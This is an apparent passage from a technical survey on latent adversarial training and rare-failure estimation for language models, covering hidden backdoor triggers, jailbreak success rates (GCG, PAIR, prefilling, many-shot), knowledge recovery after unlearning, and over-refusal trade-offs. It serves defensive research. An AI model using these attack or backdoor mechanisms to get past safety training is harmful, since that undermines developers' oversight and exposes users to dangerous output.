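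The networks covered by these results differ greatly from a language model. The proofs assume random weights and polynomial functions between the layers, and the method works less well with depth than sampling does. Training also gives weights a structure that random ones lack. Eric, describing the Center's work on networks with a trained second layer, does not expect cumulants to be enough, because the terms the method leaves out may be the largest. A network that detects the three-token trigger has this kind of trained structure, since it depends on a precise relationship among several tokens that low-order averages and correlations would hardly reflect.

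### When the estimate falls and the failures remain

Training changes the model in whatever way lowers the penalty most easily. The penalty does not act on anything the estimator leaves out, and some changes will lower the estimate without reducing the failures. This can happen even if the model is not deceptive.

GLD gives the simplest case. Suppose the difference between the target's score and the highest score averages $-12$ with a standard deviation of 2, so that GLD estimates the failure probability at about $10^{-9}$. Suppose also that the main source of failures is a trigger that appears in one prompt in a hundred million and always makes the target win. Training then reduces the standard deviation to 1.5 by making the model more consistent on ordinary prompts. The target now wins only when the difference is eight standard deviations above its average, so the estimate falls to about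 $6\times10^{-16}$. The trigger still causes a failure once in a hundred million prompts, but it is too rare to noticeably affect the average or the standard deviation, so GLD's estimate leaves it out both before and after training.

Estimates that assume independence have a different weakness. In Eric's example, training might make each of the three conditions ten times rarer, so that each holds for one input in ten million. The estimate falls from $10^{-18}$ to $10^{-21}$. But if the conditions now hold on the same inputs, the true probability is $10^{-7}$, a hundred billion times higher than before training. The penalty doesn't discourage this overlap, and if the overlap helps with ordinary tasks, the rest of the training loss will reward it. QLD has the same weakness, because it uses the values of $a$ and $b$ that occur but discards which ones occur together. It does remove simple correlations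 by whitening the activations again for each new estimate, but a dependence that appears only at extreme values could remain.

With GA-AMLS, training might shift the activations of failing prompts in a direction to which the fitted formula assigns almost no probability. The estimate would then drop even though the same prompts failed as often as before. This effect can be large. In the tests with the bell curve, a poor fit alone made most estimates for the hexadecimal prompts at least a thousand times too low.

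Training on the failures an input search finds can make the search miss those that remain. At first, many prompts near a failure may raise the target's score slightly, which guides the search. Training can remove these slight increases but leave isolated failures, and the search then returns an estimate of zero. Redwood suspected something similar of its injury classifier.

Developers can guard against these errors by keeping one estimator out of training, preferably one with different assumptions. If QLD's estimate falls a thousandfold and that of an input search stays the same, training has probably lowered QLD's estimate without making the failure much rarer. Agreement between the two is weaker evidence, because both would miss a switch that is off in every ordinary prompt. Developers can check the method more directly on a failure common enough to count. They can choose one that happens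 once in 10,000 prompts, train against an estimate made from only a few hundred, and then run a few million to see whether the true rate fell as far as the estimate. Success would not prove that the method works at $10^{-9}$, but if the estimate falls much further than the true rate, developers have good reason not to trust it for rarer failures.

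## Regions of hidden activations

Extrapolating from ordinary prompts fails for the three-token trigger if the trigger acts as a switch that stays off in all of those prompts. An adversary that can alter the model's activations can turn the switch on directly, without finding the tokens. Latent adversarial training uses such an adversary to penalize failure over a region of hidden activations, usually a ball around the activations that a known prompt produces.

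### Splitting the network at a layer

Let $h(x)$ be the activations that a prompt $x$ produces at a chosen layer, one vector per token, and let $G$ be the rest of the network, which turns them into output probabilities. The region around the prompt contains every $h(x)+\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon$. One round of training works as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt up to the chosen layer and record $h(x)$.
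2. Add a shift $\delta$ to $h(x)$ and run the remaining layers.
3. Keep the weights fixed and use projected gradient descent, the search used for embedding balls, to find a shift within the limit that makes the model fail.
4. Keep that shift fixed and update the weights so that the model gives the desired answer anyway.
5. Train on ordinary requests without any shift, to preserve useful behavior.

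If $y$ is the desired answer, $\theta$ the weights and $\ell$ the loss, steps 1 to 4 pursue the objective

$$\min_\theta\sum_x\;\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}\ell\big(G_\theta(h_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big).$$

Like other worst-case penalties, this one can fall short because the search may miss the worst point. Step 4 mainly changes how the later layers respond, since they receive the shifted activations, but developers usually let training change the earlier layers too.

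### Raising the loss or eliciting a named failure

The objective above describes an untargeted attack, in which the adversary only tries to make the desired answer less likely. Suppose the model has a secret password and the prompt asks it to correct a paragraph. An untargeted adversary may turn the answer into gibberish without ever making the model reveal the password. Training would then teach the model to keep correcting grammar despite the disturbance.

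A targeted adversary tries to produce a particular bad answer $\hat y$, such as one containing the password. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used this version. To make a model comply with harmful requests, their adversary minimizes

$$-\log P(\hat y\mid h(x)+\delta)-\log\big(1-P(y\mid h(x)+\delta)\big),$$

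where $y$ is a refusal. Training then minimizes the same expression with $y$ and $\hat y$ exchanged. The developer needs an example of the harmful answer but not a prompt that elicits it. For a failure nobody has thought of, only the untargeted attack is available.

### Reaching a trigger without its tokens

Suppose that putting the three-token trigger into a clean prompt shifts an activation at the chosen layer by some vector $v$, and this shift makes the later layers fail. To find the tokens, an adversary has to search about $10^{17}$ three-token substitutions with little to guide the search, but it can search for $v$ by adjusting a few thousand numbers using the gradient of the loss. The same applies to the model that fails on the factors of RSA-2048.

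The ball covers the trigger only if $\|v\|\le\epsilon$. Suppose $v$ has length 5, and the model begins to fail once the activation has moved 4 units in that direction. With a radius of 3, the adversary finds no failure. With a radius of 4.5, it finds the failure, but training only has to move the threshold beyond 4.5, so the trigger may still work. The radius must be at least 5 for the penalty to apply to the activation that the trigger produces.

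Random shifts are a poor substitute for adversarial ones. In $d$ dimensions, a random vector of length $\epsilon$ typically moves an activation only about $\epsilon/\sqrt d$ along any particular direction $v$. Hidden activations in Llama 2 7B have 4,096 dimensions, so this distance is about $\epsilon/64$. A random shift would have to be about 320 units long to move the activation 5 units along $v$.

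How easily the adversary can find $v$ also depends on which layer it attacks. If it attacks before the layer that detects the trigger, it has to imitate all three tokens, and it may get no useful gradient until all three are in place. After that layer, it only has to imitate the result of the detection. But an even later layer might use the trigger tokens again through another route, which training against $v$ would not necessarily block.

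### Failures that the training did not anticipate

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tested the untargeted attack. They did not expect real attackers to have access to a model's activations. They wanted to protect models against failures developers had not foreseen, so they trained without examples of the failures they would test. They tested the models for backdoors, undesirable text and vulnerability to new kinds of attack. They also compared latent attacks with random shifts and with attacks on the input, which for text models altered token embeddings.

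Researchers tested ResNet-50, an image classifier, on 18 kinds of attack not used in training. They trained many versions with different radii and plotted accuracy on ordinary images against accuracy under attack. All the best trade-offs came from training on latent attacks, which improved the area under the trade-off curve by 68 percent more than training on input attacks did. Training on small pixel changes made most versions more vulnerable to the new attacks.

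The gain was much smaller for text. Casper and colleagues trained a newer classifier, DeBERTa-v3-large, on Redwood's injury data and tested it on snippets that contractors had written to fool Redwood's classifiers. Latent attacks at layer 3 of 24 gave the best trade-offs between performance on ordinary and adversarial text, but they improved the area under the curve by only 1.1 percent more than embedding attacks did.

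They also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on a mixture of desirable and undesirable text, then trained it further on desirable text alone and measured how well it forgot the undesirable text. Latent attacks gave better trade-offs than embedding attacks on one dataset, but all the methods performed about the same on the other, apparently because its desirable and undesirable texts were too similar.

These results support the method less strongly than the word "unforeseen" suggests. Casper and colleagues chose the layer partly by comparing how robust the trained models were, which a developer could not do for a failure that had never come up. They also found latent attacks less predictable and harder to configure than input attacks.

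### Jailbreaks of Llama 2 and Llama 3

Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct against targeted attacks to make them refuse harmful requests. The adversary could shift the activations at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, with a separate limit for each layer. They combined these attacks with embedding attacks like those of Xhonneux and colleagues, and added both to ordinary refusal training, which rewards refusals and penalizes harmful answers.

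The percentages in the table are for Llama 3. Prefilling supplies the opening words of a harmful answer. AutoPrompt is a token search like GCG. Many-shot attacks fill the prompt with conversations in which an assistant complies.

| Test | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests succeed | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR succeeds | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
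| Prefilling succeeds | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| AutoPrompt succeeds | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GCG succeeds | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many-shot with GCG succeeds | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| MMLU questions answered correctly | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |
| Harmless requests answered | 100 | 100 | 99.8 |

The training made every attack less successful but lowered the MMLU score by about two and a half points. The attack figures depend heavily on the failure detector. HarmBench's automatic judge counted 54 percent of PAIR attacks on the original Llama 3 as successes, compared with 8.9 percent in the table.

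It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the latent attacks, because no Llama 3 model was trained with embedding attacks alone. A Llama 2 model was, and no attack succeeded against it more than 4.3 percent of the time. That left little room for improvement, though adding latent attacks did make Llama 2 more robust on average.

The latent method's clearest advantage was over R2D2, the training method based on GCG suffixes. For Llama 2, the latent method used 9 units of compute and R2D2 used 6,558, measured in passes through the network with refusal training as one unit. The latent method matched or beat R2D2 on all but one of the measures of robustness and general ability. The difference in GPU time was smaller, about 36-fold. Embedding attacks alone used the same 9 units of compute as the latent method.

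Sheshadri and colleagues also trained Llama 3 with untargeted attacks. This harmed general ability less than training with targeted attacks did. It protected about as well or slightly worse against most jailbreaks, but much worse against prefilling and GCG.

The targeted version also failed on some prompts. The trained Llama 3 still complied when the user posed as a student who had heard of Molotov cocktails in a history class and asked about their history and how to make one. Training with shifts around the training prompts had apparently not taught the model to refuse requests framed this way.

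### Unlearning

In unlearning, a developer tries to remove knowledge from a model instead of teaching it to refuse. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Zephyr 7B to make text about dangerous biology less likely while an adversary shifted the model's activations to make that text more likely. Afterwards the model answered 26.9 percent of multiple-choice questions on the subject correctly, compared with 37.4 percent after the same training without an adversary. Guessing would give 25 percent.

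Much of the knowledge came back easily. Retraining on the same two examples up to 20 times raised the scores to 55.4 and 63.0 percent, compared with 62.5 for the original model. Across the biology and cybersecurity tests, this retraining closed about 75 percent of the gap to the original model without latent attacks, and about 60 percent with them. The latent attacks reduced the recovery, but a region of activations doesn't include changes to the weights.

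### Replications and failures in 2025 and 2026

Later experiments confirm that training on latent attacks can protect against text attacks. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, turned three language models into film review classifiers and attacked them with GCG suffixes. The middle columns give the percentage of attacks that succeeded, and the last two give trillions of arithmetic operations per training step.

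| Model | No defense | R2D2 | Embedding attacks | Latent attacks | Compute, R2D2 | Compute, latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97 | 58 | 8 | 2 | 3,750 | 167 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 99 | 35 | 35 | 10 | 331 | 66 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 97 | 19 | 19 | 14 | 162 | 29 |

Training against latent attacks gave the best protection on all three models. Its advantage over training against embedding attacks may be partly because the latent method updated every weight, while the embedding method updated at most one percent as many parameters. R2D2 used 5 to 22 times as much compute per step, a much smaller gap than for Llama 2, and He and colleagues note that it might have improved with more training. A classifier with two answers is also a much easier case than a chatbot.

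In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) trained four chat models with targeted latent attacks as a baseline for their own defense. They attacked the embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24, with a radius of 6.0 for every model. The safety score below is 100 minus the average harmfulness, on a scale of 0 to 100, of the answers to twelve kinds of jailbreak. Another language model graded how fluent the answers were.

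| Model | Safety | Instruction following | Fluency | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 → 91.3 | 65.7 → 44.6 | 100 → 95.2 | 56.8 → 56.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 → 99.3 | 81.1 → 25.7 | 100 → 86.1 | 72.3 → 70.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 → 99.8 | 84.5 → 17.4 | 99.8 → 31.6 | 68.2 → 58.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.3 → 79.5 | 80.2 → 76.5 | 99.8 → 100 | 74.3 → 72.7 |

Safety scores rose sharply for every model, but Llama 3.1 could hardly follow instructions afterwards. A model that writes garbled text scores high on safety because it gives no useful harmful answers, so Llama's 99.8 is poor evidence of good behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues had seen only a small loss of ability in the closely related Llama 3. Assogba and colleagues report following the original procedure, but the objective they give has no term for ordinary requests. Missing stabilizing data may therefore explain some of the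 damage.

A model that resists one kind of attack can also be more vulnerable to another. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) studied attacks that use a vector representing refusal in the model's activations. Latent training concentrated refusal in fewer directions. This protected the model somewhat better against vectors taken from other models, though the paper calls the improvement "not definitive". The trained model was more vulnerable to a vector computed from its own activations, which an attacker with the weights could obtain.

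Other work has extended the method to new uses. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used it as a baseline for protecting models with public weights against later retraining, and described the gains in earlier work as modest. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) trained on personality statements, with an adversary that pushed the model to agree with undesirable ones. The language models in these experiments have at most about 9 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to current flagship systems. The experiments also don't show how the method performs as a safeguard in a deployed product.

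### Choosing the layer and token positions

Attacking hidden activations too close to the output makes the region infeasible. In the password example, some vectors at the network's last step would always produce the password. The developer will notice that even small shifts always succeed and that the loss under attack hardly falls during training.

An attack applied at too early a layer may still have to pass through the layers that recognize a trigger before it can cause the failure. If the trained model resists shifts at the chosen layer but fails under small ones a few layers deeper, the developer should move the attack or add another layer. Casper and colleagues got their best results on the injury classifier at layer 3 of 24, while Sheshadri and colleagues settled on four evenly spaced layers. A small protective module tested by He and colleagues worked poorly near the end of the network.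 This also favors early or middle layers, although they varied the position of the defense, not the attack.

Attacking several layers enlarges the region. Because the residual stream is a running sum, four shifts of length $\epsilon$ in the same direction can add up to $4\epsilon$ at the last attacked layer, ignoring the effect of the layers in between. A radius that works for one layer may therefore be too large for four.

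Sheshadri and colleagues let the adversary shift hidden activations only at the prompt's token positions. The adversary aims for a harmful answer while the model trains on a refusal, so a shift fitted to the harmful answer's tokens would not match the refusal's tokens. Shifting activations in the answer would also let the adversary push the model from each word towards the next. If even small shifts always succeed, the adversary may have access to too many positions.

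Protecting too few token positions can leave failures uncovered. He et al. showed that attention can carry a disturbance from an unprotected token to the last one. When they widened the protected stretch in their version for Pythia from the last token to the last 20, GCG's success rate fell from 61 to 26 percent. A developer can check for this problem by attacking positions that were not protected in training.

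### Choosing the radius and the stabilizing data

Developers usually choose the radius by trying several, and Casper and colleagues admit that its size is hard to interpret. If the developer has some known jailbreaks, a better starting point is to measure how far they move the activations at the chosen layer. Unknown triggers may move the activations further, but a radius that excludes the known ones is clearly too small. The radius is probably also too small if the adversary hardly ever causes a failure, even before training.

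A radius that is too large damages the model, as may have happened with Llama 3.1. The same radius can be large for one model and small for another, because the typical length of an activation varies between models and layers. Most transformers also rescale activations before each computation, so training could weaken an attack of fixed radius by making the earlier layers produce longer activations. Setting the radius as a fraction of the average activation length, as Casper and colleagues did when they compared layers, prevents this.

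The developer must also decide whether the radius limits each token position separately or all of them together. With a separate limit of $\epsilon$ for each of 20 positions, the total shift can reach $\epsilon\sqrt{20}$, or about $4.5\epsilon$.

The shape of the region also matters, since activations vary more in some directions than in others. Casper and colleagues tried allowing larger shifts where activations varied more, but found no clear difference. They also clipped the shifted activations to a single range, between the lowest and highest unshifted values in the current batch, to reduce the risk of moving them to an irrelevant part of activation space. When Sheshadri and colleagues rescaled the directions in an unlearning test, the model forgot less but kept more of its general ability. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*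 (2025) restricts the attack to the 30 percent of dimensions most relevant to safety.

As with embedding balls, a weak search can make the radius misleading. Assogba and colleagues used 16 steps with a learning rate of 0.001. If each step changes every number by at most that amount, the shift at one token position in Llama's 4,096 dimensions can be only about 1.0 long, well short of the radius of 6.0. The direction of the shifts matters too. To save compute, He and colleagues computed the shifts on a smaller copy of Pythia and trained the full model against them. Removing a quarter of the units in the copy's MLP blocks, the small networks inside each layer, raised GCG's success from 26 to 33 percent. Removing half raised it to 89 percent, presumably because the shifts no longer exposed the full model's weaknesses.

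Stabilizing data limits the damage to useful behavior. For Llama 2, Sheshadri and colleagues alternated latent training with fine-tuning on ordinary conversations. For Llama 3, they penalized changes in the model's predictions on such conversations. If $P_0$ gives the original model's predictions and $P_\theta$ the trained model's, this penalty is

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

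computed without any shift. It generally worked better, perhaps because the conversations were not as good as what the model could already write, and fine-tuning would have taught it to imitate them. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) protects ability by averaging the trained weights with the original ones, though it trains on random shifts.

If the model refuses harmless requests or writes less fluently when nobody alters its activations, the stabilizing data may be too narrow or have too little weight. MMLU alone is not enough to detect this, since Gemma 2 9B lost less than two points on MMLU while its instruction-following score fell by 55. If ordinary behavior hardly changes but latent attacks still succeed, the stabilizing term may have too much weight. The developer should then reduce that weight before changing the radius, because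 the adversary has already found failures in the existing region.

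## Activations that no prompt produces, and overly cautious models

An adversary that alters activations can cause failures that no user could cause with a prompt. Penalizing these failures does not by itself prevent any that users could cause, and it may remove useful behavior. Such penalties may explain part of the damage to Llama 3.1 in Assogba and colleagues' tests.

### Which activations text can reach

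A model can receive only finitely many prompts, because its vocabulary and context length are limited. At a given layer, each prompt produces one activation for its last token. Prompts can therefore produce only finitely many points in a space with thousands of dimensions, while any ball in that space contains infinitely many. An activation picked at random from such a ball has zero probability of matching one that a prompt produces.

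Computers round numbers, so in practice the ball contains finitely many points, but prompts can reach only a tiny fraction of them. At 16 bits per number, an activation of 4,096 numbers can take at most $2^{65{,}536}$ values, or about $10^{19{,}728}$. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{4.7n}$ prompts of $n$ tokens, while $n$ activations can together take up to about $10^{19{,}728n}$ values.

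Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, asked whether two different prompts can produce the same last-token activation. They treated the squared distance between the two activations as a function of the model's weights. For standard transformers, this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. The first case is impossible because some choice of weights gives the prompts different activations. Random initial weights therefore almost surely give the prompts different activations, and gradient descent preserves the difference. They also compared about five billion pairs of real prompts and found no matches.

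The proof assumes unlimited precision, a limitation that *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also points out. In 16-bit arithmetic, once prompts exceed about 4,200 tokens, there are more possible prompts than possible activations at one position, so some prompts must produce the same activation.

Different prompts can still produce hidden activations that are close together. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair that Nikolaou and colleagues found was 0.129 apart at the middle layer. Assogba and colleagues trained the chat version of this model with a radius of 6.0 at a similar depth. So a ball of hidden activations can contain those of other real prompts, while an embedding ball of practical size almost never contains another real prompt.

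*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations, almost surely produces an activation that matches no prompt's. Even if someone chooses the vector to reproduce another prompt's activation at one position, the activations almost surely differ at the next. When the researchers gave steered activations from three small models to an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from ordinary activations, it failed at the first token every time.

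But an exact match is too strict a test. The proof also applies to a shift of a billionth, which would hardly affect the model. The distance to the nearest reachable activation matters more when choosing a region, and Mishra and colleagues leave that to future work. The doubtful cases are off-manifold activations, which lie far from those that real prompts produce.

### Penalties that no model can satisfy

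As Christiano pointed out in 2018, an adversary that alters activations needs enough control to reproduce every failure that real inputs could cause, but with too much control it can make any model fail.

Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove a version of this for transformers. Most modern transformers rescale an activation $x$ to a limited length before computing each update $u(x)$, so the update cannot be longer than some number $M$. Suppose the adversary wants the result to be $y$. It needs an $x$ for which

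$$x+u(x)=y,\qquad\text{or}\qquad x=y-u(x).$$

The expression $y-u(x)$ always lies within $M$ of $y$, so it maps the ball of radius $M$ around $y$ into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any continuous map of a ball into itself leaves at least one point in place. That point is the $x$ the adversary needs. Repeating the argument for each update gives a suitable activation at any earlier layer.

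If some final activation makes the model begin a harmful answer, an unrestricted adversary can always produce that activation. Training cannot change this, because it holds for any weights. Jiang and Haghtalab demonstrated this kind of control by finding vectors that made GPT-2 output a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article. They add that their theorems do not apply directly to attacks made of tokens.

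Training with an unlimited radius therefore never reaches zero loss. It can still lower the loss at the points the search finds, and making refusals more likely everywhere is an easy way to do that. The same weights process ordinary prompts, so the model may start refusing those too. With a limited radius, the proof does not rule out zero loss, because the activation the adversary needs may lie outside the ball.

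A ball can also cause unwanted refusals through activations that real prompts produce. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that models do not effectively separate malicious requests from the harmless ones they wrongly refuse. Suppose the ball around a request for help with killing a person includes the activation for "How do I kill a Python process?" Training the model to refuse throughout the ball then teaches it to refuse both requests. Excluding activations that no prompt produces would not solve this problem.

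### Why unreachable activations may be worth penalizing

A developer who doesn't know a trigger can't know which activation it produces. The best available substitute may be an activation that no prompt produces but that has a similar effect. Suppose the trigger shifts an activation by $v$, and the adversary finds an unreachable shift $w$ with the same effect on the later layers. Training the model to behave well under $w$ may also stop the failure under $v$, because both depend on the same later computation. Sheshadri and colleagues weakened planted backdoors this way without knowing the triggers.

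Mishra and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3 8B that had undergone latent adversarial training. When an attack forced answers to begin with the word "Here", the original model complied with 93 percent of 572 harmful requests, and the trained version complied with none. But when the researchers steered the trained version's activations to suppress refusal, it complied with 91 percent. They measured compliance only by matching phrases in the answers, so some of the answers counted in that 91 percent may have been useless to an attacker.

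Excess caution may also be acceptable. Redwood's filter could reject harmless snippets without much loss because the generator could try again, but a chatbot user may have no alternative when the model refuses. Suppose training prevents ten failures a day among a billion queries, but makes the model refuse one more harmless request in every hundred. The model then refuses about a million more harmless requests for each failure prevented. That is too many if the failure is an insult, but may be acceptable if the failure is a working plan for a biological weapon.

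### Measuring excess caution

The simplest measure is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses, but the result depends on the requests and how the tester recognizes a refusal. Sheshadri and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write harmless requests in the style of their harmful ones, then had a program search the answers for refusal phrases. By this measure, latent training hardly changed how often Llama 3 answered the harmless requests.

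This test was too weak to rule out serious harm. The program would count garbled text as an answer if it contained no refusal phrase. The requests may also have been too easy. Training with embedding attacks roughly halved the same model's answer rate on XSTest's dangerous-sounding requests. That was a different training method, so the latent version might do better, but the drop shows how much a developer could miss by testing with easier requests.

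Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, measured refusals on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts close in meaning to harmful ones, and tested instruction following and general knowledge separately. Separate tests are better because a model can keep its knowledge and still refuse too often, or answer every request but answer badly. The test prompts must also stay out of training. A developer who trains on XSTest prompts to prevent indiscriminate refusal, as *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes doing with 200 of them, needs a different set to measure the result.

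### Training and correction to limit refusals

Earlier methods relied on large amounts of ordinary data. According to *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026), latent adversarial training used 150,000 harmless examples and 4,500 harmful ones, while CAT, the embedding method, used 200,000 harmless and 500 harmful. The method in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* uses nearly as many harmless prompts as harmful ones: 4,500 ordinary instructions and the 200 from XSTest, against 5,000 harmful prompts. The original model writes all the target answers.

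How training uses the harmless prompts may matter as much as their number. Sheshadri and colleagues altered activations only on harmful prompts, so the right answer to every altered example was a refusal. A model could learn from this to treat any unusual activation as a sign of danger. Chen and colleagues also apply the shift $\delta$ to harmless prompts and penalize

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\delta)\big),$$

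where $P_0$ gives the original model's predictions without the shift. The model then has to answer harmless requests normally even when the adversary alters its activations. They report better resistance to jailbreaks without excessive refusals, on three models released in 2023 and 2024.

*Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* describes a correction made after training, while the model is in use. Its starting point is that adversarial training can make the activations of harmless but suspicious requests resemble those of harmful ones. A linear classifier estimates the probability that an activation $h$ comes from such a request. If this exceeds a threshold $P_0$, the program moves the activation by

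$$\frac{\operatorname{logit}(P_0)-w\cdot h-b}{\|w\|}$$

along the unit vector $w/\|w\|$, where $w$ and $b$ are the classifier's weights and offset. This is the shortest move that brings the probability down to $P_0$.

The paper reports that its method balances safety and usefulness better than existing defenses against five kinds of jailbreak. But the classifier learns to distinguish harmless requests that look suspicious from plainly harmless ones. A malicious request may look suspicious in the same way, and the correction would then make it seem harmless, so a developer should repeat the jailbreak tests with the correction switched on.

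### Round and whitened balls

A round ball allows equally large shifts in every direction. A whitened ball measures each shift in standard deviations, so it allows larger shifts in directions where activations vary more.

Take an activation with two numbers that tend to rise and fall together. Along the diagonal where they change by equal amounts, the standard deviation is 2. Across it, where one rises as the other falls, the standard deviation is 0.5. If the adversary changes the numbers by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, a round ball of radius 2 and a whitened ball of radius 2 require, respectively,

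$$\delta_1^2+\delta_2^2\le4\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{(\delta_1+\delta_2)^2}{8}+2(\delta_1-\delta_2)^2\le4.$$

The whitened ball is an ellipse that reaches 4 units along the diagonal and 1 unit across it. Both regions have an area of $4\pi$, but they allow different shifts.

| Shift | Length | Length in standard deviations | Round ball | Whitened ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0.5,\,0.5)$ | 0.71 | 0.35 | inside | inside |
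| $(1,\,0)$ | 1.00 | 1.46 | inside | inside |
| $(2,\,2)$ | 2.83 | 1.41 | outside | inside |
| $(1,\,-1)$ | 1.41 | 2.83 | inside | outside |

If ordinary prompts are a good guide, the whitened ball is better, because $(2,2)$ is a common kind of change and $(1,-1)$ is a rare one. But a rare trigger may work by moving the two numbers in opposite directions, in which case the whitened ball would exclude it and the round ball would include it.

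This problem can be severe for the three-token trigger. Suppose its switch moves an activation 5 units in a direction where activations from ordinary prompts have a standard deviation of 0.01. The shift is then 500 standard deviations, so no sensible whitened ball would include the shifted activation.

Sheshadri and colleagues tried whitened attacks while training Llama 2 to forget the Harry Potter books. The familiarity scores below run from 0 to 1 and measure how much the model reveals about the books, so lower is better. In one test the prompts were in Spanish, and in another they included a summary of the series.

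| Training | MMLU, percent | Familiarity, Spanish | Familiarity, with summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 46.7 | 0.683 | 0.575 |
| Unlearning, no attacks | 45.6 | 0.038 | 0.116 |
| Unlearning, round balls | 43.9 | 0.012 | 0.039 |
| Unlearning with an adapter, no attacks | 43.2 | 0.043 | 0.130 |
| Unlearning with an adapter, whitened balls | 44.0 | 0.035 | 0.119 |

The adapter is a small set of added weights that training updates instead of the full network. The scores are some evidence that whitening preserves general ability, since whitened attacks raised the MMLU score slightly while round ones lowered it. But the two attacked models ended with almost the same MMLU score, and the whitened version scored three times as high on the summary test. The adapter also seems to have lowered MMLU on its own, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of whitening, and it didn't measure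 refusals.

### Keeping the adversary to known directions

A developer can restrict the adversary to directions with a known effect. One method, ReFAT, subtracts the average activation on harmful requests from the average on harmless ones and shifts activations in that direction. The shift tends to suppress refusal, and training then restores it. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* describes a narrower attack that changes only the dimensions where this difference is most consistent across pairs of requests.

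The restriction rules out most off-manifold activations, but it also leaves out failures that don't come from suppressing refusal, such as a trigger that makes the model reveal a password during translation. It may also leave out some jailbreaks. When Mishra and colleagues filled a prompt with 32 to 64 examples of harmful compliance, a small Llama model often stopped refusing, but its activations moved further from those produced by steering against refusal. This suggests that the jailbreak worked differently.

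Chen and colleagues widen the region by searching for several directions at once. They shift an early layer along each direction and record the resulting change at a deeper layer, averaged over a batch of harmful prompts. These changes form the columns of a matrix $C$, and the adversary maximizes the nuclear norm $\|C\|_*$, which is the sum of the singular values of $C$. Two changes of length 3 give a norm of 6 if they are at right angles, but only 4.24 if they are identical. The adversary therefore searches for large changes that differ from one another, and it needs no examples of harmful answers to do so.

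Because the method averages over prompts, it favors shifts that have similar effects on many of them, and it may miss a trigger that works only in one unusual context. A large change at the deeper layer also doesn't mean that any text could cause it, so the search can still lead to off-manifold activations.

### Staying near recorded activations

Another approach is to record activations from many real prompts and keep the adversary close to them. A simple version is Casper and colleagues' clipping, which confines each number to the range seen in the current batch. But if a number stays at zero unless the trigger is present, and no recorded prompt contains the trigger, clipping prevents the adversary from changing that number. Recording more varied prompts, including known jailbreaks, widens the allowed range, but not for numbers that stay at zero on all of them.

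A developer could also fit a density $q$ to the recorded activations, using the kind of distribution Parulekar and Liu fit for estimation, and admit only points where $q(h)$ exceeds some minimum. A minimum that keeps 99.99 percent of ordinary activations may still exclude every activation from a trigger that occurs once in a hundred million prompts.

They note that activations have heavy tails, which can remain after whitening. A developer who fits a bell curve may therefore exclude extreme activations that real prompts produce. Six standard deviations from the average, a bell curve falls to about 15 billionths of its peak. Student's $t$ distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common heavy-tailed curve, falls only to about 0.6 percent of its peak at six times its scale parameter from the average.

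High density doesn't guarantee that an activation is realistic, either. If whitened activations in 4,096 dimensions followed a bell curve, nearly all would lie about 64 units from the average. The density would be highest at the average, even though almost no activations would be there. The developer should therefore also check the distance to the nearest recorded activation.

### Penalizing probability in place of the maximum

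The remedies so far limit which activations the adversary can choose. A probability penalty instead averages the loss over random activations drawn from a fitted distribution, so a failure at one improbable point adds almost nothing. This penalty would probably give little protection against deliberate attacks. On images, Robey and colleagues' intermediate penalty preserved accuracy but gave almost none.

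For hidden triggers, the result depends heavily on the spread of the distribution. In the earlier example, the model begins to fail once its activation moves 4 units along $v$. If random shifts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in that direction, about one draw in 30,000 moves far enough to cause a failure. With a standard deviation of 0.5, only about one in $10^{15}$ does. Importance sampling could find these failures more often, but correcting for their rarity would reduce their weight in the penalty.

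## Testing the choice of region with hidden backdoor triggers

Whether a penalty over activations removes a hidden trigger depends on how far that trigger moves the activations, and nobody can measure that distance for an unknown trigger. A tester can get around this by planting a backdoor, a behavior that is deliberately trained into a model and appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A trainer who doesn't know the trigger then penalizes failure over some region, and the tester checks whether the trigger still works.

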